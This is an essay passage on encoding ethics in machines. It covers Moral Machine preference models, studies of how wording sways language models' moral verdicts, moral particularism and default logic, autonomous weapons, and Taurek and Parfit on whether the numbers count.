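*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a car decide by something like a vote. Noothigattu and colleagues used about 18.3 million choices by 1.3 million people, an average of fourteen each, to estimate a separate set of weights for each person. They then averaged the sets into one. In an emergency, the car would choose the option with the highest score under the average weights. They proved that this option is a winner under a large class of voting rules, so nobody has to choose among those rules.

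The proof covers voting by a hypothetical population described by the average weights, and the real population may differ. If nine of ten voters give youth a weight of −0.3 and the tenth gives it +4, the average is +0.13. The car would then spare the younger of two otherwise identical people, although nine of the ten voters lean towards sparing the older. Noothigattu and colleagues treat the average as an approximation, which they need because a car cannot consult over a million individual models in a split second.

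Kim and colleagues wanted to predict each person's choices from very few examples. Their model assumes that people's weights vary around the norm of a group, such as a country, so data about one member help to predict another's choices. It also estimates which weights tend to go together. For instance, a culture that values infants highly probably values pregnant women highly too. They fitted the model to each person's first eight choices and tested it on the remaining five. Its accuracy kept improving as they added people, whereas the accuracy of a version that treated everyone as unrelated did not.

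Kim and colleagues also looked at how long 1,727 American players took to answer. Players answered more slowly when the model's predicted probability of swerving was close to 50%, which Kim and colleagues take as support for the idea that people trade values off against each other. This is better evidence than the averages because it concerns what individuals do, but someone following two conflicting rules might hesitate in the same scenarios.

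Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, asked what such models leave out. They fitted a model with 22 parameters to 15.2 million choices between two groups of pedestrians. The model gave each type of character a fixed value and added penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally. They also trained a neural network with more than three thousand parameters, which could learn any combination of the same inputs. The simple model predicted choices better when there were few data, but the network predicted better once there were enough. People's choices must therefore contain regular patterns that the simple model could not express.

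The researchers found these patterns by comparing the simple model's predictions with the network's rather than with the raw choices, because the largest errors against raw data are often noise. In one scenario, more than 99% of 649 players apparently killed four humans to save a dog and three cats. Both models predicted the opposite, which suggested that the simple model wasn't at fault. When the two models disagreed in other scenarios, the researchers added features to the simple one until it predicted almost as well as the network.

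Much of the improvement came from features that compare the two groups as wholes, for example by age or sex. Agrawal and colleagues call these features "deontological principles", meaning principles that do not involve adding up welfare. They also identified three subtler effects, which they call criminal dehumanization, age of responsibility and asymmetric notions of responsibility, and confirmed them in new experiments.

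A model needs an interaction term when one feature's effect depends on another, as it would if crossing on red counted against an adult but not against a small child. In the trolley cases, the footbridge push combines personal force with using a man as a means. If these two effects simply added up in Kim's formula, the earlier approval rates for the switch, the trapdoor and the man knocked off on the way to a switch would imply about 43% approval for the push. Actual approval was lower in both experiments. These percentages come from different samples, so the calculation is rough, but it suggests that the combination needs its own weight.

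That extra weight has the same effect as the clause "B and F" in the binary rule, so better predictions don't clearly favour weights over rules. Agrawal and colleagues improved their model by adding principles to it and estimated each principle's strength from the data.

The right combinations are hard to find. By one count, an unselective search would have to consider more than 11,000 three-way interactions. More recently, *Morality is Contextual* (2025) combined language models with a statistical method that sorts human data into groups, to help find relevant contexts. With one language model, Mistral 7B, the best number of groups ranged from 7 to 14 depending on the form of the prompt, so people still have to make choices that affect which contexts the method finds.

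### The option that the game left out

All of these models learned from a game in which players had to choose who died. Players had no way to say that a car should ignore whether somebody is a man or a woman.

In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain how self-driving cars should treat various pairs of groups. Some participants had to favour one group, while others could also answer that the car should treat the two equally. Among those who had to choose between men and women, 87.7% saved the women, but 97.9% of those who could choose equal treatment did so. In another study, 89.9% of participants preferred a car that considered only facts such as the number of people over one that also considered age, sex and status.

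In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues objected that the first two answers contained the word "kill" and the third did not, although "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people" would have described the same policy. Bigman and Gray had tried a less flattering description of equal treatment in a second study, and support for it fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. Even so, 92.6% wanted the car to ignore sex. The main exception was lawfulness, where 53.1% now preferred to spare people who obeyed the law.

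Awad and colleagues also pointed out that players who wanted a car to ignore age could have ignored it themselves. If millions had done so, the effect of age would have disappeared. They also had data from 585,531 players who had used sliders to show how much each feature should matter, with the middle position meaning equal treatment. These players still favoured the young and people crossing legally. For sex and fitness, equal treatment was the most common answer. In the game they had favoured people of higher social status, but on the slider most chose equal treatment.

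The sliders are a useful check, but each one started at an estimate based on the player's own game choices, which may have influenced where the player left it. Together, the studies show fairly clearly that most people don't want cars to act on sex, fitness or status, even if their own clicks reveal a preference. The answer about age depends on the method. About 80% of participants in Bigman and Gray's first study chose to treat children and elderly people equally, while the slider users favoured the young.

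Rules about which features may enter the calculation at all are a problem for the view that people's policies consist of weights. Someone who says that a car must ignore sex is proposing such a rule. A model trained on forced choices would miss the rule and learn a weight in favour of women instead.

### Whether an average preference can be right

Even a perfect record of people's preferences would not settle whether a car should act on them. The game began as a study of how people decide, and Noothigattu and colleagues then realised that its data could also be used to automate decisions. LaCroix objects to this step because a premise about what people prefer does not by itself imply what anyone ought to do. He cites the related complaint that such projects rely on social acceptability instead of fairness or rightness, and that opinions about these dilemmas may change quickly.

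LaCroix objects that survey scores measure only agreement with average opinion, and he argues for the same reason that dilemmas make poor benchmarks (standard tests for comparing programs). An image-recognition program that labels a dog as a cat has made a mistake, but a trolley-style dilemma may have no agreed answer to compare with. He calls it a category mistake to use philosophical thought experiments for verification. Thomson, for example, used pairs of cases to test which differences matter, and a program could match the majority verdict on every case without helping to answer that question.

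Noothigattu and colleagues' partial answer is that philosophers have not agreed on the correct principles, so a society that needs a decision may have to settle for an approximation its members accept. The vote would be used only when the car could not avoid the crash and the law did not determine what the car should do. They also cite the suggestion that combining many people's views might produce a better system than any one person's views would, because individual mistakes cancel out.

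Averaging people's choices cancels out their mistakes only if they make different ones. The slider data suggest that many players shared a bias towards people of higher status, which most of them rejected when asked directly, and averaging would preserve that bias. Awad and colleagues make a more modest claim for the experiment. They say that public preferences should not necessarily be the primary arbiter of policy, but that policymakers need to know them because people may refuse to buy or tolerate cars whose behaviour they find unacceptable. LaCroix's objection does not apply to this claim, which relies on the survey only as evidence about public opinion.

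Railton's account offers another reason to take learned intuitions seriously. If people form intuitions partly by learning what harms and helps others, those intuitions may contain moral information. But people have little relevant experience to draw on when they judge a car crash in an online game, so the account supports the verdicts collected by the Moral Machine less than it supports everyday moral judgement.

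### Language models and the wording of a case

A language model also produces verdicts from learned weights, often billions of them. Unlike the models above, it has no weight assigned to a named feature such as age, so nobody can read off how much age counts. It also takes the story itself as input, rather than a list of features chosen in advance. This might allow it to use context that a list leaves out, but the wording of a case can also affect the verdict.

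*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested this with 2,939 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers had another model rewrite each post in eleven ways, then asked GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B who was at fault. Trivial edits, such as a change to the weather, altered 7.5% of the verdicts. That is hardly more than chance variation, since the models gave different verdicts in 4 to 13% of cases when asked the original question again. Retelling the story from another point of view, or in the first person without the forum's usual language, altered 24.3%.

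The way the researchers asked the question mattered even more. Two structured formats, which differed in, for instance, whether the explanation or the verdict came first, produced the same verdict in only 67.6% of cases. All three formats produced the same verdict in 35.7%, but that figure probably understates their agreement. The third format gave no instructions, so another model had to sort the free-form advice into five categories, and two human annotators who did the same sorting agreed on only 66.1% of a sample.

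Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, kept the dilemma the same but put irrelevant short texts and images before it. The 60 items were pleasant, neutral or unpleasant; one unpleasant item described a foul smell. They tested GPT-4.1 and three small models on simple moral choices, everyday actions and Reddit posts. Unpleasant texts generally made the models less likely to choose the action that followed a moral rule and more likely to condemn other people.

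The largest effect was a drop of more than 30 percentage points in the probability that Llama-3.2-3B would choose the rule-following action, even in scenarios with a clearly preferred answer. But that drop compares an unpleasant text with no text, and every kind of text lowered the model's score. Compared with neutral texts, unpleasant ones lowered the scores in these scenarios by at most slightly more than 10 points. GPT-4.1 showed no significant shift on the everyday actions or the Reddit posts. The largest effect is therefore better evidence about one small model than about language models in general.

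Language models can contradict themselves even when told to follow a single moral theory. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) asked three open models (Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B) to answer as a deontologist (someone who judges acts by rules and duties), a utilitarian or a virtue ethicist. Each model received three versions of every scenario for each theory. The researchers used language models and human annotators to translate the answers into logical statements, then checked each pair for contradictions. The proportion of contradictory pairs ranged from almost none to 78%, depending on the theory and the scenario.

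Some of these contradictions may have innocent explanations. The three versions raised slightly different moral tensions, so a sensible person might answer them differently, and a translation error could create a contradiction that was not in the original answers. All three models were also fairly small. Still, the result shows that telling a model to be a utilitarian doesn't guarantee that it will apply the principle consistently, as HERA's formula does.

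Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, found the opposite problem, too little variation. They gave 13 models, among them Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek R1, six classic dilemmas, including the trolley problem. Other language models rated each answer on the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment to universal principles. The top two stages accounted for 86% of the answers, compared with about 20% for human adults. Each model's ratings also barely changed from one dilemma to another, with consistency scores above 0.90, where 1 is perfect consistency.

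Kasat and colleagues' ratings measure the style of the justification, not the verdict, so they do not establish the conclusion that the models produce the same answer whatever the problem. Two answers could both receive a high rating for appealing to human dignity, even if one used it to justify turning the trolley and the other to forbid the shove. Kasat and colleagues also found that some models gave high-stage justifications for choices that fitted a lower stage. This is more worrying, because the justification is then a poor guide to what produced the verdict.

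These studies don't support the claim that language models respond only to patterns of wording. If the models did, trivial edits should have changed many more verdicts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also found that narrators received more blame when they admitted they had reacted the same way before, which is arguably relevant to whether they were at fault. But irrelevant details, such as the order of the questions and the smell of a room, sometimes changed the result too. People have similar weaknesses, since their verdict on the loop case depends on which trolley case they have just read.

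A more direct test would compare how two kinds of change to a story affect a model's verdict. Moving the heavy object in the stories of Ned and Oscar changes only a few words but determines whether the man's body is the means of rescue. Retelling Ned's story from his sister's point of view changes almost every sentence, but the man's body is still the means of rescue. If the model has learned the distinction between means and side effects, the first change should affect its verdict more than the second.

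## The view that no finite set of rules settles every case

A list of rules and a table of weights both use a fixed set of features and a fixed way of combining them. Particularists doubt that any fixed set is enough to settle every case. The idea goes back to Aristotle, who wrote that generalisations about conduct hold only for the most part and that judging a particular case depends on perception. Its best-known modern versions come from Jonathan Dancy and John McDowell, though McDowell doesn't usually call himself a particularist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), Dancy has done more than anyone to develop the radical form of the view.

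### Judgement without a formula

McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, argues that a kind person must notice when something will upset people, but must also recognise when the important fact is instead that somebody has a right to something. Kindness therefore requires a sense of fairness and, by the same argument, every other virtue. McDowell doubts that anyone could write down what a kind person knows as a set of principles. However subtle the rules were, cases would turn up in which "a mechanical application of the rules would strike one as wrong". This could happen even if the person who wrote them had not changed her mind, because no general formula could have captured her view.

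The trolley literature fits this description quite well. When a rule gave an unwelcome verdict on a new case, such as the hospital gas or the borrowed nail file, philosophers usually changed the rule and kept their own verdict. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, a chief motive for particularism is that brilliant philosophers have searched for true moral principles throughout history without finding any that won wide agreement. This is fairly weak evidence, because philosophers also disagree about the verdicts, so no formula could satisfy them all, and because the failure of short rules is little reason to think long ones would fail.

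McDowell argues mainly against the common assumption that anyone who judges consistently is following a rule, even if they can't state it. He borrows Ludwig Wittgenstein's example of a man who is told to keep adding 2, gets as far as 1000, then writes 1004 and 1008 and won't admit to a mistake. Everything the man did before that point, including saying that he was adding 2 each time, fits both our understanding of the instruction and his. Imagining a mechanism in his mind that produces the numbers gives us no further reason to expect him to go on as we do. McDowell thinks we expect it because people share a sense of what counts as similar. If even arithmetic relies on this shared sense, a moral judgement isn't irrational just because it relies on it openly.

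This removes one reason for believing in a moral formula, but it doesn't show that none exists. McDowell accepts that the number series has a formula, which a pocket calculator can apply. His case against a moral formula rests largely on the claim that codification looks implausible "to an unprejudiced eye", which Mikhail would probably reject.

McDowell's account of competing considerations is a more specific challenge to weighted models. Suppose someone misses a pleasant party to comfort a friend in trouble. Several facts about the evening could have moved her, but she chose as she did because she saw her friend's trouble as the salient one. McDowell thinks that when a virtuous person sees a situation this way, the salient fact "silences" the others, so that in that situation they give her no reason at all, rather than a weaker one. An additive model would give the party a small positive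 weight, and enough small attractions would together outweigh the friend's trouble. To represent silencing, the model would need a rule that sets some weights to zero in some situations, and McDowell denies that anyone could write such a rule to cover every situation.

### Facts that change the force of other facts

Dancy argues from holism about reasons. PhilPapers' *Moral Particularism* quotes him as saying that what is a reason in one case may be no reason in another, "or even a reason on the other side". For example, the fact that a remark would be funny can be a reason to make it, a reason not to make it, or neither.

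Dancy also distinguishes reasons from facts that affect whether other facts count as reasons. In the switch case, suppose the lone workman has persuaded the passer-by to promise not to touch the switch. Her promise counts against throwing it, though perhaps not enough to let five people die. If he got the promise at gunpoint, it counts for nothing. The threat is a disabler, a fact that stops another fact from being a reason. The absence of threats is an enabler, because it allows an ordinary promise to count as a reason but is not itself a reason to leave the switch alone.

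An intensifier strengthens a reason without being a reason itself. A bystander has a reason to throw the switch if doing so will save five people, and arguably a stronger one if nobody else can reach the switch in time. If the tracks were empty, being the only person able to reach the switch would be no reason to throw it. An attenuator weakens a reason. For example, some people might think the reason to save the five is weaker if the five had ignored repeated warnings to leave the track.

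Some facts seem to count in favour of an act in one case and against it in another. The pleasure an act would give somebody usually counts in its favour. But if a spectator would enjoy watching the workman die, his pleasure doesn't make throwing the switch any better, and many would say it makes it worse.

Dancy argues from holism to particularism. Cullity and Holton (2002), in *Particularism and Moral Theory*, discuss a more cautious position between the two, a "weak" particularism on which some facts change their force from case to case and others always count the same way.

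### Two features that reverse each other

An example shows why holism alone doesn't rule out rules. Five people are on one track and one person is on the other. Let A be "the five are on the main track" and B be "the trolley is heading for the main track". Throwing the switch always sends the trolley onto the track it is not heading for.

| A | B | Effect of throwing the switch | Verdict by counting lives |
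|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | The trolley hits one instead of five | permissible |
| true | false | The trolley hits five instead of one | impermissible |
| false | true | The trolley hits five instead of one | impermissible |
| false | false | The trolley hits one instead of five | permissible |

Whether each feature counts for or against throwing the switch depends on the other. The five being on the main track is a reason to throw the switch if the trolley is heading there, and a reason not to if it isn't.

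No pair of additive weights can reproduce these verdicts. Let a and b be the weights of A and B, let c be a constant, and suppose an act is permissible when its total score is above 0. The four rows then require:

c + a + b > 0

c + a ≤ 0

c + b ≤ 0

c > 0

Adding the first and last lines gives 2c + a + b > 0. Adding the middle two gives 2c + a + b ≤ 0, which contradicts it. A different threshold wouldn't help, because the constant c can absorb it. Yet one line of Boolean logic gets every row right:

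permissible if and only if (A and B) or (not A and not B)

An interaction term, like those in the Moral Machine models, would do the same job.

A particularist may object that A and B are hardly moral reasons, because what matters is whether fewer people die, and this has the same force in every row. That is true, and generalists, who think morality rests on principles, often explain apparent reversals by looking for a deeper feature whose force is constant. But the formula would work equally well if A and B were moral features with nothing deeper behind them, since it needs only a finite table in which no row has two verdicts.

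To conclude that no finite set of rules is enough, the particularist must add that modifying facts are endless. One such position, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Holton, accepts that every moral truth has a principle that explains it but denies that any finite set of principles explains them all.

In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith, who oppose particularism, give an example in which new facts twice reverse a moral verdict. Somebody breaks a promise, and we judge the act wrong. We then learn that breaking it was necessary to save a life, and we judge it right. Later we learn that many more people died as a result, and we judge it wrong again. A rule can easily cover these three stages, but the particularist expects further facts to keep reversing the verdict without limit.

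Examples can't show whether a finite set of rules settles every case, because some rule will fit any finite number of examples. Even a rule that fits every case so far may fail on the next one.

### Duties that other duties can outweigh

In 1930, W. D. Ross accepted some of this but kept principles. He listed prima facie duties, such as keeping promises, showing gratitude, helping others and not injuring them. An act that falls under one of these duties is always obligatory in a sense, but a conflicting duty may matter more in the circumstances. In the footbridge case, the duty to help the five conflicts with the duty not to injure the man.

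Ross didn't think it useful to look for exceptionless principles about what to do overall. He thought the agent has to study the situation and judge which duty matters most, and that this judgement is never more than an opinion. A program could store his list of duties and report conflicts, as the Z3 solver did, but Ross gave no numerical weights for resolving them, so a programmer who used weights would be adding them to his theory.

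Dancy thinks that even Ross's list of duties claims too much, since a promise made at gunpoint doesn't seem to give any reason to keep it. A defender of Ross could answer that the duty was always to keep promises made freely. The particularist will point out that this revises the rule again and ask how anyone knows that no further revisions will be needed.

The dispute may matter less in trolley cases than elsewhere. If weak particularism is right, some features always count the same way, and the death of an innocent person is plausibly one that always counts against an act. The basic trolley stories use few other features, so they are among the easiest cases for a short list of rules. Some particularists also accept principles that contain moral terms, such as that an act's being just always counts in its favour. A program could apply that principle reliably, but only after someone had decided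 which acts are just. McDowell expects every general formula to have this problem, because it will contain terms that raise hard cases of their own. The word "means" raised one in Foot's story of the cavers and their dynamite.

### Whether moral words need a pattern

Jackson, Pettit and Smith reply that people who learn a word like "right" from examples can apply it to new cases. The case for a moral grammar starts from a similar ability. If right acts had nothing in common that we could describe without moral words, learners would have nothing to carry over from the examples. They conclude that there must be a pattern, though it may be very complicated and perhaps nobody can state it. This is compatible with holism, because a pattern can include reversals, as the table above does.

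McDowell had already given a particularist account of this kind of learning. A pupil sees what to do in a few cases and hears some explanation of why. His ability to go on to new cases is remarkable, but it would be at least as remarkable if he had worked out a universal formula that his teachers never told him and could not have stated. McDowell finds it simpler to say that teaching changes which similarities the pupil notices, and that this works because people share a nature and way of life. In *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (2013), Tsu defends the thesis that acts described by the same moral word need not share any natural feature. Jackson, Pettit and Smith say that this thesis conflicts with the platitude that words apply to things because of how the things are. Tsu finds their argument unconvincing and concludes that particularism remains viable.

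McDowell's account seems right about what pupils are aware of. But a trained neural network also learns to recognise similarities without anyone stating a formula, and its weights and arithmetic are themselves a finite formula. If a person's brain works in a roughly similar way, some enormous rule describes the verdicts that person would give. That would support codifying what people judge but not what is right, since people may be wrong about the cases that matter.

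Particularists would also deny that such a rule is a moral principle. Nearly all philosophers agree that two acts can't differ morally without differing in some other way, which guarantees some true generalisations linking moral facts to non-moral ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, particularists and their opponents generally agree that these generalisations are not principles, because they may be vast lists of alternatives, contain irrelevant details and explain nothing. A programmer might accept a list that explained nothing if its verdicts were correct, but she couldn't write it without already knowing those verdicts, and she would have no short principle for identifying wrong entries.

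### Rules that mention their own exceptions

In *Principled Ethics*, Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge deny that holism leads to particularism. For example, under the rule "a promise counts in favour of doing what one promised, unless somebody obtained it by threats", a promise is a reason in some cases but not in others, as holism requires, and the rule states exactly when.

*Turning on Default Reasons* (2007) adds a worry about accepting holism while rejecting principles. The combination suggests that "an enormous range of considerations can be reasons for action". If nothing general restricts the range, the trolley's colour might be a reason to turn it in a strange enough context, and it becomes hard to say why we should attend to a death but not to the colour.

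Dancy answers that some facts are default reasons. A death counts against an act unless something prevents it from counting, while the colour of a trolley counts only if something else makes it count. This matches how people think, but it brings the particularist closer to those who defend principles, because "a death counts against an act unless something prevents it" looks like a principle with an open-ended exception. A particularist can reply that the sentence only summarises past experience, and that we must still look at each case to know whether anything prevents the death from counting. McKeever and Ridge would presumably agree about looking at the case. They defend principles as a "regulative ideal", an aim that guides moral inquiry even when nobody has reached it.

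The American philosopher John Horty gives default reasons an exact form in *Reasons as defaults* (2012). He uses default logic, which the computer scientist Raymond Reiter invented to represent reasoning with exceptions by adding default rules to ordinary logic. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, an "extension" is a set of conclusions reached by applying as many of the default rules as possible without contradiction, and it includes only what the rules and logic support.

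A version of the footbridge case needs four default rules. S again means "fewer people die if the agent acts", H means "the agent uses the man's body to stop the trolley", C means "the man has agreed to it", and T means "the agent got his agreement by threats".

d₁: if S, the act is permissible.

d₂: if H, the act is impermissible.

d₃: if C, set d₂ aside.

d₄: if T, set d₃ aside.

If S and H are true and no other fact is known, d₁ and d₂ conflict. If neither has priority, they produce two extensions, one in which the act is permissible and one in which it is not. This is a reasonable way to represent a dilemma. The table shows the results if d₂ has priority over d₁.

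| Known facts | What happens | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| S | d₁ applies alone | permissible |
| S and H | d₂ defeats d₁ | impermissible |
| S, H and C | d₃ removes d₂, so d₁ applies | permissible |
| S, H, C and T | d₄ removes d₃, so d₂ applies again | impermissible |

Each new fact reverses the verdict, as in the story of the broken promise. C is a disabler of the objection in d₂, and T disables C. Horty also lets default reasoning set the priorities among the rules, which offers a way to represent intensifiers and attenuators. So a finite list of general rules can produce the behaviour that Dancy describes. Horty's book includes a chapter that evaluates Dancy's argument.

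For these four facts, the ordinary binary rule "S and (not H or (C and not T))" gives the same verdicts as the default rules. But when somebody discovers another exception, they can add one line to the list of default rules instead of rewriting the formula. Default rules also let a machine, like a person, reach a verdict without first checking every possible exception.

The particularist can reply that this convenience hides the problem. The machine permits the push in the third row because it has no record of a threat. If it lacks a rule about people who agree because they are drunk, it will permit that push too, with no sign that a rule is missing. Default logic provides no way to tell when the list of exceptions is complete. A kind person may notice that the man is swaying and slurring his words without being told to check. But people also miss exceptions, so comparing them with programs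 requires knowing how often each does, and neither McDowell nor Dancy offers evidence on this.

### Right verdicts and right reasons

In 2015 the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser turned uncodifiability into an objection to autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without direct human control. A blog post about their work, *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015), summarises the argument in three steps:

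1. An autonomous weapon can exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement is codifiable.
2. Moral judgement is not codifiable.
3. Therefore, autonomous weapons cannot exercise moral judgement.

The post criticises the first step. A programmer can instruct a machine to infer moral principles from many sample cases, without listing any herself. The language models in the previous section return verdicts on trolley cases in roughly this way, whether or not they are reliable.

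The argument also seems to need "codifiable" to mean two different things. If it means that some finite program would give the right verdicts, the first step is plausible, but McDowell's and Dancy's arguments don't establish the second step. If it means that people could state the principles in a usable list, the second step is more plausible, but the first is probably false.

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser have another argument, which would apply even if machines made moral decisions as well as people do. They hold that anyone who kills in war must act for the right reasons, and that a machine cannot act for moral reasons. They compare the machine to a sociopathic soldier who can't appreciate such reasons, and think we should be uneasy about sending him to war even if he attacks only legitimate targets. McDowell makes a similar point about kindness. Someone who helps others only for the sake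 of his reputation may do what a kind person would do, but his acts don't show that he is kind.

The blog post compares a human soldier with a machine. The soldier has sound moral judgement but is slow and chooses a morally inappropriate target 20% of the time. The machine can't use moral reasons and does so 5% of the time. The percentages are invented, but they make it hard to prefer the soldier simply because he understands what he is doing. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser partly concede this. They regard machines' inability to act for the right reasons as a serious objection that other considerations can outweigh, such as machines making far fewer mistakes.

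Young (2022), in *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?*, compares autonomous weapons with real soldiers. Soldiers are likely to act for the right reason, but some will act from hatred or revenge, whereas a machine can't act for a wrong reason because it can't act for any reason. Young concludes that reasons alone would favour human troops only if the troops were ideal, and that even then the machines might be preferable because they save lives. This is persuasive if acting for a wrong reason is worse than acting for none, but someone who thinks the target is owed a decision by a being capable of caring about his life will reject it. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, develop a similar objection from the claim that machines can't understand the value of human life, though they admit that critics have found it difficult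 to explain why being killed by a machine should be morally different. Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, rejects the argument from right reasons as unsound, and *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* denies that autonomous weapons are morally problematic in principle.

If no finite set of rules settles every case, we have reason to expect wrong verdicts from a rule-based program, such as permitting someone to push a drunk man who "agreed". Testing the program on new cases can reveal such errors, and we can often correct them by adding a feature or a rule. The view has little bearing on whether the program understands why deaths matter, because a machine could lack that understanding even if a complete moral code existed and it followed the code perfectly. A program that correctly permits throwing the switch because "S and not M" is true may still lack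 this understanding. More test cases won't reveal the lack, since the program's answers are already right, and another rule won't fix it.

How much a program's lack of understanding matters depends on its use. A philosopher who wants to know what a principle implies for a list of trolley cases needs only the correct output, like someone using a calculator. The lack of understanding matters more when the machine itself throws the switch, particularly under the double effect principle, where the agent's intention counts. A program can correctly classify as wrong the act of Mikhail's agent who throws the switch in order to kill, without intending anything itself.

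## The view that people are not interchangeable units

Most of the rules so far include the variable S, "fewer people die if the agent acts". Its value depends only on how many people are on each track. If the passer-by's mother takes the place of the one workman, S stays true and the verdict stays the same. Some philosophers think this is right. Others think counting lives leaves out something morally important, though they disagree about what.

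### The archbishop and the chambermaid

In *Political Justice* (1793), the English philosopher William Godwin imagined a fire at the palace of François Fénelon, the archbishop of Cambrai, in which a rescuer can save either Fénelon or a chambermaid. Godwin argued that the rescuer should save Fénelon, even if the chambermaid is the rescuer's mother, because Fénelon is about to write *Telemachus*, a book that Godwin believed had made thousands of readers wiser and happier. A revised edition replaces her with a valet who might be the rescuer's father, brother or benefactor, and reaches the same conclusion. "What magic is there in the pronoun 'my'", Godwin asked, that could overturn an impartial judgement? He thought that the valet himself should choose to die.

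Godwin considered the objection that we owe our parents gratitude. He replied that a kind act deserves respect because it shows virtue, and it shows just as much virtue if the kindness went to somebody else. He argued that two people can't both be right to prefer their own benefactors, because one benefactor can't be both better and worse than the other. But this assumes that anyone who saves her mother is claiming that her mother is the better person, which she may not believe.

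Although Godwin ignores relationships, he doesn't count everyone equally. If Fénelon's book would help thousands, Godwin's principle could favour saving him over five workmen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William Godwin* suggests that his position looks closer to perfectionism, which values developing human abilities, than to utilitarianism, because he ties usefulness so closely to truth and wisdom. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William Godwin (1756–1836)*, he later listed neglect of private affections among the first edition's errors.

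### David and the five strangers

Godwin's critics might accept adding lives together and object only that a mother should count for more. Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, rejected adding lives together. He used Foot's case of a scarce drug that can save either five patients or one who needs all of it, whom he called David. Most people think the drug's owner should save the five, other things being equal.

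Suppose that David is the owner's friend and the five are strangers. Taurek thought the owner may give David the drug, and he expected many readers to agree. A special obligation can't explain this, because people who think she may save a friend usually don't think she must. She might have a duty to save David if she had promised him the drug, or were his parent or doctor.

The owner's only remaining reason to save David is that she likes him, and Taurek argued that a preference is too weak to cancel a real duty. If the five had a contract for the drug, or if they were soldiers and the owner was their army doctor, liking David would not release her from her duty to them. So if she may save David just because she likes him, she never had a duty to save the five.

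Taurek's other argument starts from David's point of view. If David owns the drug and somebody tells him to give it up because five deaths are worse than one, he might ask, "Worse for whom?" It is worse for each of the five if the five die, and worse for David if he dies. Nobody loses more than one life, so nobody suffers a loss five times as great as David's. Taurek thought that David would wrong nobody by keeping the drug, and that a third person would therefore wrong nobody by taking David's side.

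Taurek accepted that we should save five valuable objects from a fire rather than one, if each is worth the same to us. But he thought we care about a person's death mainly because of what that person loses, and he saw no reason to combine separate people's losses into a total.

If all six were strangers, he would toss a coin and give everyone an even chance of survival. He would do the same for one person against fifty. The philosopher John T. Sanders considers the proposal for one person against ten billion.

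The drug owner in Taurek's example only chooses whom to help, whereas the passer-by in the switch case would endanger a workman who is otherwise safe. If five deaths are no worse than one, it is hard to see what would justify sending the trolley towards him. Taurek's view therefore seems to remove the usual reason for throwing the switch, as well as the utilitarian reason for the shove.

### Whose arm, and whose friend

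In *Innumerate Ethics*, the British philosopher Derek Parfit (1978) answered that Taurek had overlooked agent-relative permissions, which depend on who is acting. Many people think someone may keep his own arm rather than save a stranger's life. It does not follow that a bystander may save that man's arm and let the stranger die, because the arm is not hers. Taurek accepted that she may do this. Parfit could think of nobody else who both allowed people to put themselves first and denied that this permission was agent-relative.

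The same distinction explains why David may keep his own drug. If the drug instead belongs to a friend who slightly prefers David to the others, Parfit thinks most people would say that she should save the five. If she loves him, his death would be a terrible loss to her, and the duty to save strangers may not require such a sacrifice. A contract or a military duty might require it, but those are special obligations she took on. In either case, somebody with nothing to lose still has a reason to save the five.

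Parfit also defended adding up harms. It makes sense to say that fifty headaches in one person's life would involve more suffering than one migraine. If fifty people have one headache each, the total is about the same. No one person feels that total, but the person with fifty headaches doesn't feel them all at once either. If suffering could be added up only when one person felt all of it, we could just as well require that he feel it all at one moment, and then most of the suffering in his own life would not add up.

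Parfit accepted that tossing a coin has some value, since it gives David a chance. But when one person might lose an arm and another might lose her life, tossing a coin would also give the first person a chance, and the difference in what they could lose outweighs the value of that chance. Parfit believed that the difference between one death and five outweighs the value of David's chance too. He thought we save the larger group because we give equal weight to everyone: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more."

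Parfit's point about permissions is convincing, because it explains the judgements Taurek relied on without making the five irrelevant. His final remark is less convincing, because someone who tosses a coin also treats everybody equally, by giving each person the same chance. Anyone who thinks the numbers should count still has to explain why equal treatment favours the larger group.

### An extra person and a tie

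*Don't Count on Taurek* (2014) points out that many non-consequentialists, who deny that outcomes alone determine what is right, also think Taurek went too far. Two of them, Kamm and the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon, have offered an argument for saving the larger group that does not depend on adding up people's losses.

Suppose that one person is in danger on each of two rocks and a boat can reach only one rock in time. Their claims to rescue are equally strong, so the captain tosses a coin. If another person is then added to the second rock and she still tosses a coin, the newcomer can complain that his life has made no difference to her decision. If she goes to the second rock instead, the person on the first can't make the same complaint, because his claim counted in full. An equal claim balanced it, and the newcomer's claim broke the tie. In Taurek's case, one of the five balances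 David and the other four break the tie.

Otsuka objected that the argument reintroduces the addition it was supposed to avoid. The newcomer's claim is no stronger than that of the person on the first rock. It breaks the tie only if the captain considers it together with the claim of the newcomer's neighbour.

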